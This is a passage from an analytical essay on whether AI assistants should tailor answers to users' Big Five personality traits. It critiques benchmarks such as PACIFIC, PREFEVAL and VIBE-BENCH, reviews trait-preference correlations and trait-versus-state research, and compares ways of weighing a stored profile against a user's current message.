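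The larger loss is detail, because high and low labels on five traits allow only 32 profiles, while three settings on 90 dimensions allow 3⁹⁰, a number with 43 digits. Most of those combinations will never occur, and extra dimensions are useless if a system can't estimate them. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists choosing the dimensions and tracking how preferences change as unsolved problems. Learning directly from preferences doesn't always improve results either. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites studies in which such methods beat models without personalisation, and another in which the ordinary models often did as well or better.

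A sensible design would use trait scores as a starting guess and give them less weight as direct evidence builds up. Mara's first Saturday plan could draw on her introversion, but by the tenth, the plans she has accepted and rejected should matter more.

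## Whether traits predict what a user wants from an answer

Using Mara's trait profile as a first guess makes sense only if people with similar profiles tend to want similar things. A trait covers many situations, whereas a preference is what a person would choose on a particular occasion from a set of options, such as four holidays or two answers to a question.

Two people with the same very high openness score may want quite different holidays. One goes to a new country every year, while the other returns to the same cottage each summer to paint. Curiosity probably accounts for much of the first person's score, and creative imagination for much of the second's. Money, small children and health problems also affect the choice, but a trait profile doesn't include them.

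A trait can be useful even if it predicts a preference only weakly. If high openness raised the chance that someone prefers to visit a new country from 50 to 57 per cent, a travel assistant that used the score would be right slightly more often than one that guessed. The profile's value depends on how strongly traits correlate with preferences.

### Personality and taste

The best evidence concerns music, because researchers have pooled many studies of it. In *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, Schäfer and Mehlhorn (2017) looked at the Big Five and sensation seeking, an appetite for intense and novel experiences. They sorted music into five styles: mellow, unpretentious (country, for example), sophisticated (classical and jazz), intense (loud rock) and contemporary (electronic and dance music). The 30 correlations between the six traits and five styles averaged 0.058,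 and only six reached 0.1.

A trait score with a correlation of 0.058 to liking a musical style correctly predicts whether someone is above or below the median for liking it about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The strongest correlation with a Big Five trait, 0.21 between openness and sophisticated music, raises this to 57 per cent.

*Musical Preferences Predict Personality* (2018) reports an online study in which 22,252 people listened to unfamiliar musical excerpts. Their reactions explained 1.2 to 2.6 per cent of the variation in trait scores, equivalent to a correlation of at most 0.16. The table shows the significant correlations from both studies, as listed in *Associations between musical preferences and personality in female secondary school students* (2020), which gives the pooled correlations without their signs.

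| Trait | Pooled studies (strength only) | Online listening study |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sophisticated 0.21, mellow 0.16, intense 0.12 | Sophisticated 0.16, mellow −0.12, contemporary −0.11 |
| Extraversion | Contemporary 0.12 | Unpretentious 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | Unpretentious 0.10 | None |
| Conscientiousness | None | None |
| Neuroticism | None | None |

The study of schoolgirls found none of these correlations, but only 264 pupils rated the music. Their correlation of 0.11 between openness and sophisticated music has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.01 to 0.23. That range includes both figures in the table, so the result is weak evidence against them. *Universals and Variations in Musical Preferences*, which covers 53 countries, also found that open people react more strongly to sophisticated music and extraverts to contemporary music. The links are probably real but small.

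One explanation is that the five traits are too broad, as a researcher quoted in *Study finds musical tastes predict personality traits and political orientation* (Dolan, 2019) argues. Using narrower facets would probably help a little. If they helped as much as they did in the BFI-2 study, the correlation would rise from 0.21 to about 0.23. Measurement error also lowers the correlation. If the trait and taste scores each had a reliability of 0.8, the correlation without error would be 0.26.

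Zhao and colleagues, who created PACIFIC, describe the link between traits and preferences as well documented, citing research on what people watch, read and listen to. The links with musical taste, though well documented, are too weak to predict much about one listener.

*Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences among 32 students who completed four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without being told which. The students came in equal numbers from Keirsey's four temperaments. "Rationals", whom Keirsey describes as analytical, rated GPT-4's helpfulness 4.3 out of 5 on average and Claude's 3.7. "Idealists", the imaginative and values-driven type, rated GPT-4 3.6 and Claude 4.4. Across all students, the averages were almost equal, at 3.87 for GPT-4 and 3.85 for Claude.

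Each student used only one model, so each comparison is between four people and four others. The rationals' difference was 1.31 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 2.8 if each student counts as one observation. One or two easily pleased students could have produced it. If the finding held up, average ratings would hide strong differences between personality types.

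### How PACIFIC turns traits into preferences

PACIFIC tests whether a language model can use personality to predict preferences that a user has never stated. It contains 1,200 invented preferences on twenty subjects, from home cooking to moving house. Each is paired with a question and four possible answers, one that fits the preference and three that go against it. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro invent each preference to follow from a personality, then write a question to which the usual safe answer would probably be wrong for someone with that personality.

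One invented user, for example, enjoys live music only from the standing area close to the stage and asks how to get tickets for a city music festival. The right answer is a pass for the pit at the front, and the wrong ones are a reserved grandstand seat, a cheap seat in the uncrowded upper levels and a quiet private lounge.

Each trait rating of a preference or an answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. The festival-goer's preference gets 7 out of 7 for extraversion, with a confidence of 0.9. Zhao and colleagues' strict filter requires a confidence of at least 0.7, and 803 of the 1,200 preferences pass it. Each preference gets one of ten labels, high or low on one of the five traits.

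The scores follow two rules. The first, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, is that people prefer things that resemble them, so an organised person wants an organised plan. This rule comes from self-congruity theory, which holds that consumers like products that match their self-image. The same rule would give anxious people stressful experiences, so for neuroticism Zhao and colleagues assume that people high in the trait want safety and reassurance, while people low in it want efficiency and will accept risk. When changing planes, someone high in neuroticism would want a three-hour wait, and someone low in it would want a tight 45-minute connection.

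The rule for neuroticism is more sensible than copying the user's personality, but it still infers too much from the trait. Low neuroticism makes the risk of missing a plane easier to bear, but it gives a traveller no obvious reason to enjoy rushing for one. Whether they want to save two hours depends more on their plans.

### The scores with and without matched preferences

In the main test, a model answers 200 questions, twenty for each of the ten labels, and Zhao and colleagues average two runs. The prompt includes five of the user's preferences, never the one that reveals the answer. In the "mixed" condition, the five come from various traits. In the "matched" condition, all five have the same label as the question, so the festival question might come with statements about large dinner parties and busy open-plan offices. Another condition adds the trait label to each matched preference.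 The last condition removes the text and gives only the user's trait labels and the four answers' trait scores.

| Model | No preferences | Mixed | Matched | Matched, with labels | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.75% | 29.25% | 63.00% | 76.00% | 37.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.75% | 29.50% | 88.75% | 89.00% | 8.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.50% | 63.50% | 97.50% | 99.00% | 97.25% |
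| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.00% | 61.50% | 99.25% | 99.25% | 97.75% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Matched preferences greatly improved every model's score, and Gemma, the smallest model, gained another 13 points from the labels. Gemma scored 63 per cent with the five matched preferences and 61.75 per cent when two unrelated ones were added. A reminder to consider the user's personality raised its matched score to 67 per cent.

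When Gemma was given only labels, it did well on most of the high traits and very badly on the low ones. It answered every high-openness question and 97.5 per cent of the high-extraversion questions correctly, but none of those for low extraversion or low agreeableness. It seems to have picked answers with high trait scores regardless of the user. The two strongest models did not have this problem, so it is a weakness of small models and does not show that low traits are uninformative.

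Gemma was also poor at identifying low traits. When given the stated preferences and asked which trait they showed, it was right every time for high traits but only 0 to 40 per cent of the time for low ones. Its overall accuracy of 54.5 per cent implies an average of about 9 per cent for the low traits. Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to a bias towards socially desirable descriptions, but Gemma usually missed low neuroticism too, which is socially desirable, so a general tendency to answer "high" fits better.

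Yet Gemma used low-trait preferences well when it didn't have to name them. With five matched statements, it answered 95 per cent of the low-conscientiousness questions correctly, compared with 42.5 per cent of the high-conscientiousness ones. It apparently matched the statements to answers directly, without first inferring a trait. A personalised system may therefore work better with the user's own words than with a score extracted from them.

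### Finding matched preferences without labels

Outside a test, a user's preferences have no trait labels, so a system has to work out which preferences are relevant. Zhao and colleagues use a retriever made of two small language models, one that turns the question into a vector and one that does the same for each stored preference. The system then adds the preferences with the most similar vectors to the prompt. An ordinary retriever tends to return statements on the same subject as the question. For the festival question, it might find a remark about ticket prices and miss one about loving crowded markets, which is a better clue to where the user wants to stand.

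Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the retriever on pairs. A question and a preference that share a trait form a positive pair, and those with different traits form negative pairs. The usual training loss for a retriever of this kind is

loss = −log [e^s(q, p⁺) / (e^s(q, p⁺) + Σ e^s(q, p⁻))]

Here s is the similarity between two vectors, q is the question, p⁺ is the preference with the same trait, and the sum runs over the preferences with different traits. If the similarity is 2 for the positive pair and 1 and 0 for two negative pairs, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises the positive pair's similarity to 3 and lowers the first negative pair's to 0, the loss falls to 0.09.

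With the ordinary retriever, Gemma answered 30.25 per cent of questions correctly, about the same as with mixed preferences. The fine-tuned retriever raised this to 43 per cent, a clear gain that required no labels at the time of use, but still 20 points below the score with hand-picked matched preferences. Switching to GPT-4o-mini would raise the score more, since that model scored 50.5 per cent with no information about the user.

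The paper argues for a compact summary over a long history, citing a fall in Gemini's accuracy from 61.5 to 59.5 per cent when the number of mixed preferences increased from five to twenty-five. The extra twenty preferences didn't improve accuracy, but a two-point drop on a few hundred questions could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that they reduced it.

### Whether the questions could have shown anything else

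PACIFIC cannot show that traits predict preferences, because its preferences were written to fit the traits. A filter strengthens the link by requiring the right answer to have the same trait label as the preference, and the wrong answers either to have the opposite label or to show the trait less clearly. The dataset therefore leaves out real people whose preferences don't match their traits, such as extraverts who would rather sit in the grandstand. Two models could find the right answer about 97 per cent of the time from the labels alone, but this figure only measures how consistently the dataset fits the rules used to build it.

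The matched condition also relies on information that an assistant wouldn't have. To choose five matched preferences, the researchers need the question's label, which includes the direction of the answer the user wants. An assistant might infer from a question about festival tickets that extraversion is relevant, but it couldn't tell from the question whether the person asking is high or low in it.

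The test also builds each "user" from five statements drawn at random from those with the same label, rather than from a real person's history. A real extravert has a job, health problems and four other traits, and some of her preferences will conflict with her extraversion. The test measures whether statements with the same label are similar enough to help a model choose an answer, but not whether the same person would agree with all of them.

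Fifteen annotators reviewed the data, and the first version of the study reports 95 per cent agreement with the generated labels on a sample of 200 preferences. The annotators could confirm that wanting to stand in a crowd sounds extraverted, but finding out whether extraverts want to do so would require asking them.

The questions may also contain an unintended clue. GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5 per cent without being given any preferences, about twice what guessing would give. In the festival example, all three wrong answers offer some distance from the crowd, and only the right one puts the user in the middle of it. Writing one answer that fits and three that don't could easily make the right answer the odd one out, and a capable model might choose it for that reason.

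### Questions written without traits in mind

PREFEVAL offers a fairer test of matching by trait because its questions were not written to fit the Big Five. Other researchers wrote its 1,000 preferences and questions to test whether models recall what users tell them in long conversations. Many models did so less than 10 per cent of the time after only ten turns.

Zhao and colleagues labelled the preferences afterwards and found 613 that clearly expressed a trait. Hardly any expressed low conscientiousness, low agreeableness, low neuroticism or high extraversion, so the researchers tested only the other six labels. Gemma scored 46.25 per cent with no preferences, 67.5 per cent with mixed ones and 82.5 per cent with matched ones.

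The gain from matching is 15 points here, less than half of the 34 points on PACIFIC, as one would expect if part of PACIFIC's gain came from the way it was written. Adding the labels to the matched preferences made no difference, and fine-tuning the retriever raised accuracy only from 74.6 to 80.8 per cent. Mixed preferences raised accuracy by 21 points without any reference to personality.

This is better evidence than PACIFIC's own questions, but it has the same main weakness, which is that the five preferences come from different dataset entries and not from one person. People who want to avoid crowds at a concert may well want to avoid them at a museum. PREFEVAL shows that a model can use such a pattern if it exists, but has no data on how many people follow it.

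### When the history doesn't resemble the preference

In PACIFIC and PREFEVAL, the prompt often contains statements that resemble the right answer. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) tests cases where it doesn't. For example, a user might have talked about work and sport in ways that suggest high conscientiousness, and now needs support after an argument. The past conversations contain nothing about how the user likes to deal with distress, so the model would have to infer it from personality.

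The dataset has 3,504 invented people and 12,239 conversations, all written by language models. Each person is high in one Big Five trait, low in one or two others, and has two to four past conversations. In the first task, the person describes an upsetting event and the model must choose one of eight ways of managing emotions, then write a supportive reply that uses it. The second task concerns jobs and hobbies and doesn't involve the Big Five. The researchers checked the 128 test cases by hand.

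The study tested six models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and separately fine-tuned six smaller ones. The table shows how often the models chose the expected strategy.

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5% |
| All past conversations | 18.4% |
| Past passages that share words with the request | 21.5% |
| Past passages with a similar meaning | 22.7% |
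| A summary of the user | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 2,532 examples (smaller models) | 18.0% |

The best single result was about 28 per cent, by Mistral Small with a summary. A program that always chose "social support" (turning to friends or family) would be right about 25 per cent of the time across the dataset, because that is the expected strategy for 883 of the 3,504 people. None of the methods beat this baseline on average.

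Failure to detect the trait does not seem to be the main problem. In a separate check, models fine-tuned to identify the person's dominant trait from the conversations were right more than 96 per cent of the time. Telling two fine-tuned models the trait raised their accuracy on the strategies only from about 18 to about 21 per cent. But when the conversations included an explicit statement of the preferred strategy, both models got every case right. Training on worked examples that named the trait and the matching strategy also helped a lot.

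Jiang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to learn the connection between traits and strategies, but the researchers partly invented that connection themselves. Their table allows only avoidance and suppression for people high in neuroticism, and only reappraisal (seeing the situation differently) and acceptance for people high in openness. They based the table on research into which strategies people with each trait tend to use, which again confuses how users behave with the help they want.

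A model that suggests problem solving to an anxious user would therefore be marked wrong, even if the user welcomed the advice. When the researchers had GPT-5-mini work out the connections from the data, its answers differed markedly from their table. The low scores therefore reflect disagreement with this table as well as any failure to reason about personality.

A program that knew each person's dominant trait and always chose the most common strategy for it would still be right only 52 per cent of the time across the dataset, because the choice of strategy also depends on the event. Jiang and colleagues describe such connections as weak guides for new users that should never override what a user has said. That seems right, and it applies equally to PACIFIC's rules.

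### How much a description of a person explains

Researchers can measure the value of a user description before building anything. They collect many people's judgements of the same items and calculate how much of the variation the description explains. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, did this for ten sets of ratings in which people judged, for example, whether a comment was toxic, ironic or polite. Their "persona variables" included age, gender and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits. They modelled each rating as

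rating = average + effect of the text + effect of the persona variables + remainder

The persona variables explained between 0.5 and 10.6 per cent of the total variance, measured as the variance of their effect divided by the total variance. The text usually explained much more, and in most of the datasets over 40 per cent of the variance remained unexplained.

Personalisation concerns how people differ over the same text, so it is better to exclude the variation explained by the text itself. In the dataset where persona variables explained 10.6 per cent of the total variation, the text explained about 24 per cent. The persona variables therefore explained 14 per cent of the remaining variation (10.6 / 75.7). For politeness, the same calculation gives between 2 and 3 per cent.

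Adding the persona to a prompt helped to the extent that the persona was informative. Persona variables explained 72 per cent of the variation in how Americans voted in 2012. Across survey questions, persona prompts improved predictions more when these variables were more strongly linked to the answers. The best model captured 81 per cent of the variation that a regression trained on people's actual answers could explain. For ratings of texts, the gains were small and inconsistent. Adding the persona improved GPT-4's predictions for irony but worsened them for one set of toxicity ratings.

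None of the datasets included personality scores, and Hu and Collier suggest that traits might account for some of the unexplained variation. The music results give little reason to expect traits to account for much of it, since a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to 4.4 per cent of the variation and one of 0.058 to 0.3 per cent.

A person's own past judgements are more direct evidence of what they want than any description, but the first few may add little. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a method that shows a model up to eight of someone's judgements and has it predict others. With eight examples, accuracy was 52.5 per cent for judgements of helpfulness, compared with 48.3 per cent when the examples came from other people. The majority opinion predicted individuals' judgements with 77 per cent accuracy, but that figure is inflated because only three people judged each item and each person's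 own vote counted towards the majority. A majority of three includes at least two people, so its accuracy can't fall below 67 per cent. The four-point gain over other people's examples is the more useful figure, and a trait profile would need to at least match it to be worth using.

### Data that could settle the question

Simulated users can't show whether traits predict what a user wants from an answer, because a model playing an introvert will choose what it predicts introverts would choose. Its choices can also depend on how the description of the simulated person is worded. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), rephrasing one such description raised from 49 to 73 per cent the share of judgements that changed with the order of the two answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also reports that models trained to rate personalised answers reached a correlation of only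 about 0.3 with human ratings, and argues that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

A convincing study would therefore give many real people the sixty-item questionnaire and have them ask their own questions on a wide range of subjects. For each question, they would choose between an answer written for their own profile and one written for a randomly chosen stranger's, without knowing which was which. If people chose both equally often, any apparent benefit of personality prompts would come from livelier or more specific writing.

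The study would need about 780 people to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between a trait and a preference. If answers matched to the profile won only 52 per cent of comparisons, the study would need about 4,900 independent choices to show that this was more than luck. PACIFIC has enough questions for quick tests of models, but it records no real choices.

Some comparisons should appear twice, several weeks apart, because people don't always choose the same way. If they repeat their earlier choice 75 per cent of the time, and each choice reflects a stable preference plus independent chance, no method could predict single choices correctly more than about 85 per cent of the time. A profile's accuracy should be judged against that limit. The answers being compared should also be similar in length and confidence. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026)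 reviews evidence that raters favour assertive answers and ones that agree with them, and that models trained on human judgements favour long ones.

The hardest test for trait scores is whether they add anything to what an assistant could learn by asking the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds its test from the needs that individual users expressed for each question, without reference to traits. A study of real choices could also collect such statements, then check whether trait scores improve the predictions of a model that already has those statements.

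Such a study is feasible. Researchers have already recontacted PRISM participants to evaluate personalised fine-tuning. Adding a personality questionnaire to a similar project would take each participant perhaps ten minutes.

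## Lasting traits and momentary states

Tom is usually calm, and his questionnaire score for neuroticism is below average. The night before an operation, he tells his assistant that his heart is racing and he can't stop reading about deaths under anaesthetic. Under PACIFIC's rule that calm people want efficiency, his trait profile would favour a brisk checklist, but his message suggests that he needs reassurance first.

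The message shows Tom's state, meaning how he thinks, feels or behaves at a particular time, while his profile describes his lasting traits. Both can be accurate, so the assistant has to decide how much weight to give each. Psychologists argued over a similar question for more than twenty years.

### The person-situation debate

In 1968, Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that behaviour is too inconsistent for broad traits to describe people well. Correlations between trait scores and behaviour, or between the same person's behaviour in two situations, seldom exceeded 0.30, or 0.40 at most. Critics of traits concluded that situations matter more, and that people overestimate how consistent others are.

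W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, argues that a correlation of 0.40 is not small. David Funder and Daniel Ozer recalculated results from classic experiments on situations, including Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, and found effects equivalent to correlations of 0.36 to 0.42. A later review put the typical situational effect in social psychology at 0.21. These figures are a good answer to the claim that situations predict behaviour better than traits, although each experiment changed only one or two features of a situation and real situations have many. The chapter also equates a correlation of 0.40 with 70 per cent correct predictions, which holds if the trait and the behaviour each have only two values. If both follow bell curves and are split at the median, the formula used earlier for inferred scores gives 63 per cent.

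The other reply is that a trait describes a person's average behaviour, and averages are much more predictable than single acts. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) describes studies in which people rated their own behaviour several times a day. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, which supports Mischel. But people's averages correlated at about 0.9 from one week to another, which supports his opponents. Fleeson concludes that both sides were right, because traits predict long-term trends well and single moments poorly.

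These results are compatible. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.3 and each person gives 20 ratings a week, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a correlation of 0.90 between weekly averages.

On this view, a trait is the centre of a person's varying states. Tom's panic is an unusually high value for him, so it doesn't show that his profile is wrong. Fleeson also reports that people differ reliably in how much their behaviour varies, a difference that a five-number profile leaves out.

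### Dividing variation between people and moments

Suppose Tom, Mara and Ana each send three messages, and someone rates the anxiety in each message from 1 to 7.

| User | Asking for a recipe | Before a work deadline | Night before an operation | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Mara | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The between-person variance is the variance of the three averages, which is 1. The within-person variance is the average of the three users' own variances, (7 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 3. The between-person share of the variation is

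between / (between + within) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

The other 75 per cent is variation within people. Some of it is common to all three users, who are more anxious before an operation than when they want a recipe. Some is particular to one person, such as Tom's jump from 2 to 6.

In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, Lindner, Stieger and colleagues (2023) calculated this share for 962 people who rated their behaviour up to four times a day for six days. It ranged from 16 per cent for extraversion to 26 per cent for neuroticism and agreeableness, and averaged 23 per cent. They cite other studies that found about 35 per cent. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* reports just over 50 per cent for students' moods. The share depends on what researchers measure and in whom, so no single figure applies to every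 assistant's users.

Measurement error lowers the between-person share because random error differs from one rating to the next and so counts as within-person variation. In Lindner and colleagues' study, about 83 per cent of the within-person variation in extraversion was reliable. Removing the unreliable part would raise the between-person share only from 16 to 19 per cent. The students' ratings of negative mood were noisier, with a within-person reliability of 0.59, and the same correction would raise their between-person share from 52 to about 65 per cent. People's states still vary a lot after this correction.

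Knowing the situation helps only a little in predicting a state. The participants in Lindner and colleagues' study were more extraverted when with friends, but the correlation was 0.26, and most of the other correlations were weaker. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, give the example of two commuters in the same traffic jam, one frustrated and the other calmly enjoying music. They conclude that interpretation is a main reason why people's states are related to how they see a situation. An assistant that finds an operation in Tom's calendar therefore needs his own words to tell whether he is frightened.

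### The Chameleon study

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same calculation to text. Its dataset, Chameleon, contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with three posts per person, each from a different subreddit (a topic-based community). The median post is 186 words long.

The researchers scored each post on 26 psychological dimensions: the Big Five, ten values such as achievement and security, five measures of motivation and psychological needs, and attitudes to six kinds of risk.

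1. Two tools extracted features from each post. SEANCE matches words against dictionaries and produces about 250 numbers for qualities such as emotional tone. LangExtract uses GPT-4o to pick out revealing passages and interpret them.
2. GPT-4o answered 171 questionnaire items as if it were the post's author, once using SEANCE's features and once using LangExtract's.
3. The researchers put the two sets of scores on a common scale and averaged them.

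On average, differences between people accounted for 26 per cent of the variation with SEANCE and 28 per cent with LangExtract. Harry and colleagues conclude that the remaining 72 to 74 per cent reflects people's states, and that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as stable differences do.

Some of their checks support the scores. With both tools, posts in a subreddit for people with suicidal thoughts scored higher on neuroticism and lower on competence than posts in a general one, and posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. The scores evidently capture something about a post, but it may be the topic rather than the author's state, since a post about savings will mention security whatever its author is feeling.

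### Error and topic can look like state

Across posts, SEANCE and LangExtract scores for the same dimension correlated at only 0.06 on average. Two tools that measure the same thing should agree, so most of the variation in at least one set of scores must come from error or from the tool itself.

Harry and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, the correlation between each post's two 26-number profiles, which averaged 0.71. This is weak evidence of agreement about individual posts. Nearly everyone scores higher on benevolence than on willingness to gamble, so the profiles of two unrelated posts would probably correlate strongly too.

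The formula also overstates the between-person share when each person has only three posts. If users had no lasting differences, their averages would still differ by chance, with a variance one third that of single posts. The formula would then give (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 per cent, although the true share is zero. The usual correction subtracts a third of the within-person variance from the between-person variance. For Tom, Mara and Ana, that leaves 1 − 3/3 = 0, so their nine ratings provide no evidence of lasting differences.

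Harry and colleagues name a method that normally includes this correction, but they warn that sampling error inflates their between-person figure, which suggests they left the correction out. The results fit this explanation, since the combined scores for all 26 dimensions had between-person shares of 25 to 30 per cent. With the correction, the average would fall from 27 to about 4 per cent, and the figure for neuroticism would be below 1 per cent.

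Harry and colleagues argue that the low share can't be just noise because it is so similar across dimensions and tools. But if they did omit the correction, noise alone would produce a share of 25 per cent for every dimension and tool. They also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that only 5.3 per cent of users had all three posts in the same type. Assigning posts at random to six equally common types would give 2.8 per cent, and more if some types were more common than others.

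A corrected between-person share of 4 per cent would mean that one post reveals very little about its author's lasting traits. It would make the within-person share even larger, as Harry and colleagues say, but it wouldn't show that the within-person variation was psychological. In the Facebook study by Marengo and colleagues, participants posted an average of 59 entries in one year and 35 in the next, and the traits that the models inferred from the two years correlated at 0.44 to 0.60. If a year's score behaves like an average over that year's posts, these correlations imply a similarly low between-person share of 2 to 3 per cent for a single post.

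To check for differences in topic and style, Harry and colleagues subtracted each subreddit's average from its posts' scores. In the invented example, subtracting each situation's average raises the between-person share of the variation from 25 to 60 per cent, because it removes the anxiety that everyone feels before an operation. In Chameleon, the share barely changed, falling from 27.3 to 26.6 per cent. Harry and colleagues take this as evidence that writing style doesn't explain their result. But the small change also means the subreddit explains little of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that context is the main influence.

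The check is also crude. Half of the posts come from two broad subreddits, one for general questions and one for relationships, where people write about very different things. Another 604 subreddits have fewer than ten posts each, so subtracting a subreddit's average removes part of each post's own score. A better design would have people write about the same subject on different days.

### Do language models ignore a user's state?

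Harry and colleagues also claim that language models are "state-blind". They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B a description of one of the six psychological types, such as "distressed-vulnerable" or "driven-assertive", followed by one of 127 questions. The questions asked for political opinions or posed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lie to protect someone's feelings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the answers' average similarity in meaning was 0.77 for Llama, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Qwen.

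However, the model was told in its prompt that it was the person described and should "respond authentically as this person". The experiment therefore tested role-play and provides no evidence about whether GPT-4o would comfort Tom. The descriptions also listed general tendencies and included no message written in a particular mood.

The claim that different types received essentially identical answers is too strong even for role-play. It is based on the finding that each type's answers differed by about the same amount, 0.19 to 0.22, from those given without a description. Answers can differ equally from that baseline and still differ from each other, and even the most similar pairs of types had answers that differed by about 0.17. When asked whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, Llama gave a worried, self-doubting answer when playing the distressed type, and an answer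 that called the idea too simplistic when playing the driven type.

The researchers also tested three reward models, which score answers during preference training. Each scored the same GPT-4o answers with and without a description of the user. The distressed description raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered Skywork's by 1.12. But each model's scores moved in the same direction for all six types, so the mere presence of a description may explain most of the change.

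Harry and colleagues argue that an answer should get the same score whoever the user is, which conflicts with their view that answers should adapt to the user. GPT-4o wrote these answers without any information about the user, and a brisk one may well be worse for someone who is panicking. A reward model could be right to score it lower for that person.

### Reading changes from one day to the next

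*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* provides better evidence on whether models can detect states. Its 108 participants recorded an average of 15 diaries each and reported their symptoms every evening. Six models scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, and the researchers averaged the models' scores.

The models' scores had an average correlation with self-reports of 0.42 between persons, meaning that people with higher average scores also tended to report more symptoms on average. Within persons the correlation averaged 0.28, meaning that a person's scores tended to rise on days when they reported more symptoms than usual for them. Both correlations were highest for negative affectivity, the problem closest to neuroticism, at 0.61 and 0.43.

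If the scores follow bell curves, a within-person correlation of 0.28 gives a model a 59 per cent chance of correctly telling whether someone is above or below their own usual level that day. For negative affectivity, the chance is 64 per cent. These predictions are useful but far from dependable. The comparison also favours the between-person figure because it draws on about fifteen diaries per person, while each daily judgement relies on one. When the researchers compared the models' scores with a questionnaire from the start of the study, the between-person correlation fell to the same level, 0.28.

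Most of these diaries described fairly ordinary days. Tom's message is much easier to interpret because he says he is frightened. Daily monitoring for small changes in mood would produce many false alarms, but a model can respond to a plain statement of fear without such monitoring.

### What to do with a panicked message

One option is to update the stored profile after every message:

new score = old score + w × (message score − old score)

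The weight w sets how far each message moves the profile. Suppose Tom's stored anxiety score is 2 out of 7. The night before his operation, he sends ten messages that score 6, and after he recovers, he sends ten that score 2.

| Weight (w) | After one panicked message | After ten | After ten calm ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 5.77 | 2.21 |
| 0.05 | 2.20 | 3.61 | 2.96 |
| 0.02 | 2.08 | 2.73 | 2.60 |

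Giving new messages a high weight makes the profile follow Tom's recent mood, while a low weight means it changes little when he needs help but still reflects the bad night after he has recovered. The ten panicked messages also share one cause, so a system should count the evening as a single observation.

Suppose the between-person share is 3 per cent for one conversation, similar to the estimate for a single Facebook post. To best estimate a user's trait, a system with no other information should give that conversation a weight of 3 per cent and the population average 97 per cent. After 30 separate conversations, their combined weight should be about 48 per cent. Even an estimate that changes this slowly can be wrong if people use the assistant mainly when they have problems. Someone who asks it only about medical worries will seem anxious however many conversations the system averages.

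A second option is to store the trait and estimate the state again in each conversation. The assistant can then reassure Tom tonight and return to his usual brisk style next week. It can also notice that his message is unusual for him by comparing the two scores, but their difference is less certain than either score. If the standard error is 0.5 points for the trait estimate and 0.8 for the state estimate, it is 0.94 for the difference.

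The larger risk is that the assistant uses the trait to dismiss the state. It might treat Tom's fear as probably exaggerated because he is usually calm, when his fear deserves at least as much attention as anyone else's. The system also needs a rule for deciding when a state has become a lasting change. If Tom is still anxious three months after the operation, his old profile may no longer describe him.

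The third option is to ignore the profile and respond only to the current request. This is probably enough for Tom's message, and it avoids using an outdated profile or storing information about one bad night. It works less well when the message reveals little about the user. Ana, who worries a lot, might ask only what time she has to stop eating before surgery. An assistant without a profile would give her only the time, while one with her usual level of anxiety on record could add a sentence about what will happen when she arrives.

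Combining the second and third options seems best. The current message should set the tone whenever it shows how the user feels, and the profile should only fill in what the message leaves open. A wrong guess about Ana would add one unnecessary sentence to her reply, but if the profile overrode Tom's message, he would get a checklist while he was frightened.

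## Whether adapting to personality helps the user

An accurate trait profile does not determine how an assistant should treat the user. Suppose Ana, who worries a lot, asks whether she should take a job in another city. The assistant could follow any of three policies.

A mirroring assistant takes on the user's traits, so with Ana it would sound worried too, go through everything that could go wrong with the move, and perhaps suggest that she wait. A complementing assistant supplies what the user lacks, so it would stay calm, remind her that she can move back, and pick out the few risks worth checking. The remaining policy is to use one good manner for everyone, so Ana would get the same friendly comparison of salaries and rents as Tom.

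If u is the user's score on a trait from 1 to 5, and a is the level the assistant displays, the policies are

mirroring: a = u
complementing: a = 6 − u
one manner: a = c, the same number for every user

If c is 3 and Ana's neuroticism is 4.5, the assistant's level is 4.5 if it mirrors her, 1.5 if it complements her and 3 if it stays at c. For someone who scores 3.2, the three levels are 3.2, 2.8 and 3, and few people would notice the difference in a chat. Most people score near the middle, so the choice of policy matters mainly for those with unusual scores. A developer can also use different policies for different traits. PACIFIC's rules, for example, mirror four traits and complement neuroticism.

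### Liking an answer and being better off

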